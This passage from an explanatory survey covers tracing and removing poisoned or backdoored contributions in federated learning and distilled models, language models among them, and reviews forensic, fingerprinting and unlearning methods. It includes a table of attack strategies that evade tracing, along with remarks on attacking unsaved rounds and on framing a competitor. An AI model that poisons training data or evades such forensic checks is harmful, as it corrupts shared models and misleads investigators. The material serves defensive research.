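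By analogy, an investigator with only the finished student model might be able to show that a hospital's archive influenced it, but not that one mislabelled scan did. The 25 poisoned examples that biased Chaudhari and colleagues' teacher would probably be far too few for such a test to detect. If the hospital is a member of the group, its archive's influence isn't in dispute. The investigator needs to know which member caused the fault, and Li and colleagues' experiments couldn't test that because they had only one teacher.

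### Recognising a source model by its output

Other researchers try to identify a student's teacher from the student's behaviour. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that shared phrases are unreliable evidence, but that students copy their teachers' patterns of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a student model with an earlier version of itself. If the later version predicts text from one candidate teacher much better than the earlier version did, that candidate is probably the teacher. In controlled tests, this method picked the right teacher out of four for all 19 students. Without the earlier version for comparison, the same measure identified the right teacher for at most 29% of any one teacher's students.

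A federation could easily keep earlier versions of its models. However, Rawat and colleagues assume that at most one candidate is the teacher, whereas every member of a federation is a teacher. They leave the case of a student with several teachers to future work, as does *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025), which traces reasoning skills back to a teacher.

A teacher can also mark its output on purpose. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, designed such a mark for companies that want to prove that someone trained a model on their output without permission. A secret key selects half the vocabulary as "green" after each pair of tokens, and the teacher favours green tokens that a student is likely to learn. The owner later checks whether the suspect model gives green tokens more than half the probability. If the average over $n$ contexts is $g$, the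 chance of a result at least this high from an unrelated model is at most

$$e^{-2n(g-1/2)^2}$$

With 1,000 contexts and an average of 55%, that limit is 0.7%. If seven clients contribute equal amounts of text, each with its own key, and each mark is a seventh as strong, the average for each key falls to about 50.7%. The limit is then 90%, which is no evidence. The investigator would need 49 times as many contexts to bring the limit back to 0.7%. Xu and colleagues found that the signal weakens as the marked share of the training data falls, though not necessarily in proportion.

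Such a mark would be more useful for catching an outsider who copied the group's model than for finding a culprit inside the group. A dishonest client could leave out its mark, or use another client's if it got hold of the key. Even a genuine mark shows only that the model learned from a client, not that the fault came from that client.

### Removing the culprit's contribution

Once the group knows the culprit, the first step of the repair is cheap. If the server stored the average $\bar{Y}$ and the culprit's predictions $Y_k$, the average without the culprit is

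$$\bar{Y}_{-k} = \frac{N\bar{Y} - Y_k}{N-1}$$

For the cat photo with one attacker among five clients, this turns 70% cat, 10% dog and 20% truck back into 88% cat, 12% dog and 0.2% truck. No client has to train anything. If the server used secure aggregation, it can't do this because it never had $Y_k$.

This fully repairs only the first poisoned round. After that, the honest clients' stored predictions also contain some of the poison. In the spread model, removing the attackers from round 11 lowers the false answer's probability only from 69% to 65%. Weight-sharing systems have the same problem. The survey *Federated Unlearning* (2024) describes FAST, which subtracts malicious clients' stored updates from the final model, but honest clients calculated their later updates from an already poisoned model.

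A thorough repair starts with a rollback, in which each client restores a copy of its model from before the first poisoned round. The group then repeats the rounds from that point on without the culprit. If the culprit was there from the start, clients can go back to the models they had before the collaboration, which are clean unless someone poisoned the public dataset. Repeating the rounds takes as much work as running them the first time, and all the honest clients have to take part again.

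Jia and colleagues tested the simplest repair, retraining without the accused clients. In one case where FLForensics had found 18 of 20 attackers, retraining lowered the attack success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%, and accuracy rose from 81.9% to 82.8%.

### Designs that make removal easier

A group can reduce the retraining needed to undo harm by keeping its sources separate from the start. *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning for Distillation* (Quan, Li and Montana, 2025) divides the student into several smaller models, each with its own teachers. Each smaller model learns from one teacher, then from two together, and so on, saving a copy at each stage. If one teacher changes, only the smaller model that learned from it goes back to an earlier copy and retrains on new predictions.

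Suppose 20 teachers are divided among five small models, with four teachers each. By Quan and colleagues' formula, with one saved copy per stage, replacing a teacher takes about 15% of the work of retraining the whole student. But a bad teacher has much more influence on its own small model than it would have in an average of 20. The calculation assumes the teachers don't learn from one another, but in most federations they do.

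*Heterogeneous Decentralized Machine Unlearning with Seed Model Distillation* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) goes further by keeping each client's contribution separate. Each client trains a small copy of its model on public inputs and sends it to its neighbours. The neighbours store the copy and combine its predictions with their own only when they need an answer. To remove a client, they delete its copy, which takes less than a minute.

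This design should also make tracing easy, because a hospital could run the bad scan through each stored copy and see which ones classify it as healthy. With five clients and models of different sizes, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was two to five points higher than when clients trained alone. When all clients had the same large model, accuracy was about four points lower than with a method that merges their weights. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a client's knowledge never spreads beyond its direct neighbours, but this limit would also stop a backdoor from spreading further.

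Other methods try to remove a client's influence from a finished model, but two of them need that client's help. In *Federated Unlearning* (2022), the departing client reverses its own training, and in *Towards Robust Knowledge Removal in Federated Learning with High Data Heterogeneity* (2025), it sends the server a record of what the model learned from that client's data alone. This may suit a hospital that leaves on good terms, but an attacker has no reason to cooperate and could use the request to poison the model again.

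Distillation can bring back what a repair removed. Ye and colleagues describe an older method that subtracts a client's updates and then distils from the original model to recover the lost accuracy. They point out that this also restores some of the removed client's information, which might include a backdoor if the client planted one.

### Copies already passed on

All these repairs work only within the group. By the time the radiologist notices the white square, a hospital may have installed the model in scanners, given it to a partner or used it to train another model. Ye and colleagues note that even inside a network, a removal request may never arrive if the clients that linked two parts of the network have left.

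A record of contributions lists only senders, so the group can't use it to warn everyone affected. The group would also need a record of who received each average and who received the models trained on it. Even then, it could only ask an outside company to retrain or delete its copy of a model.

### Does the prospect of being traced deter attackers?

Tracing could still prevent harm if it discouraged people from attacking. Jia and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by testing attackers who try to avoid FLForensics. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, in percent.

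| Attack | Attack success rate | Malicious clients missed | Honest clients accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| In every round | 68.2 | 0 | 0 |
| In every fifth round | 73.0 | 0 | 0 |
| In every tenth round | 11.6 | 0 | 12.5 |
| In each round with 50% probability | 54.5 | 10 | 1.3 |
| In each round with 20% probability | 20.0 | 35 | 1.3 |
| Trigger in a random position | 10.2 | 30 | 0 |
| Trigger of 2 × 2 pixels | 0.1 | 100 | 12.5 |

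Jia and colleagues conclude that attackers must either risk being traced or do little damage. This is mostly right, but when attackers attacked with 50% probability, the attack kept four fifths of its effect and two of the 20 attackers escaped the trace. The tests also don't cover an attacker that knows which rounds the server saves and attacks only in the others. Saving rounds at random and keeping the choice secret would make this attack harder.

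These results show how well attacks can evade a trace, not whether the risk of being traced deters attackers. Deterrence depends first on whether anyone notices the attack. If users notice one backdoor in five and the trace then identifies the culprit 95% of the time, the attacker has only a 19% chance of being identified. Deterrence also depends on the culprit having something to lose, which someone using a disposable false identity does not. If a hacker used a hospital's server, the trace leads to the hospital, which may make hospitals more careful but is unlikely to deter the hacker.

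Penalties also make false accusations more serious. Jia and colleagues leave to future work the case where someone deliberately constructs the bad input that starts the investigation. A dishonest member might be able to choose an input that implicates a competitor.
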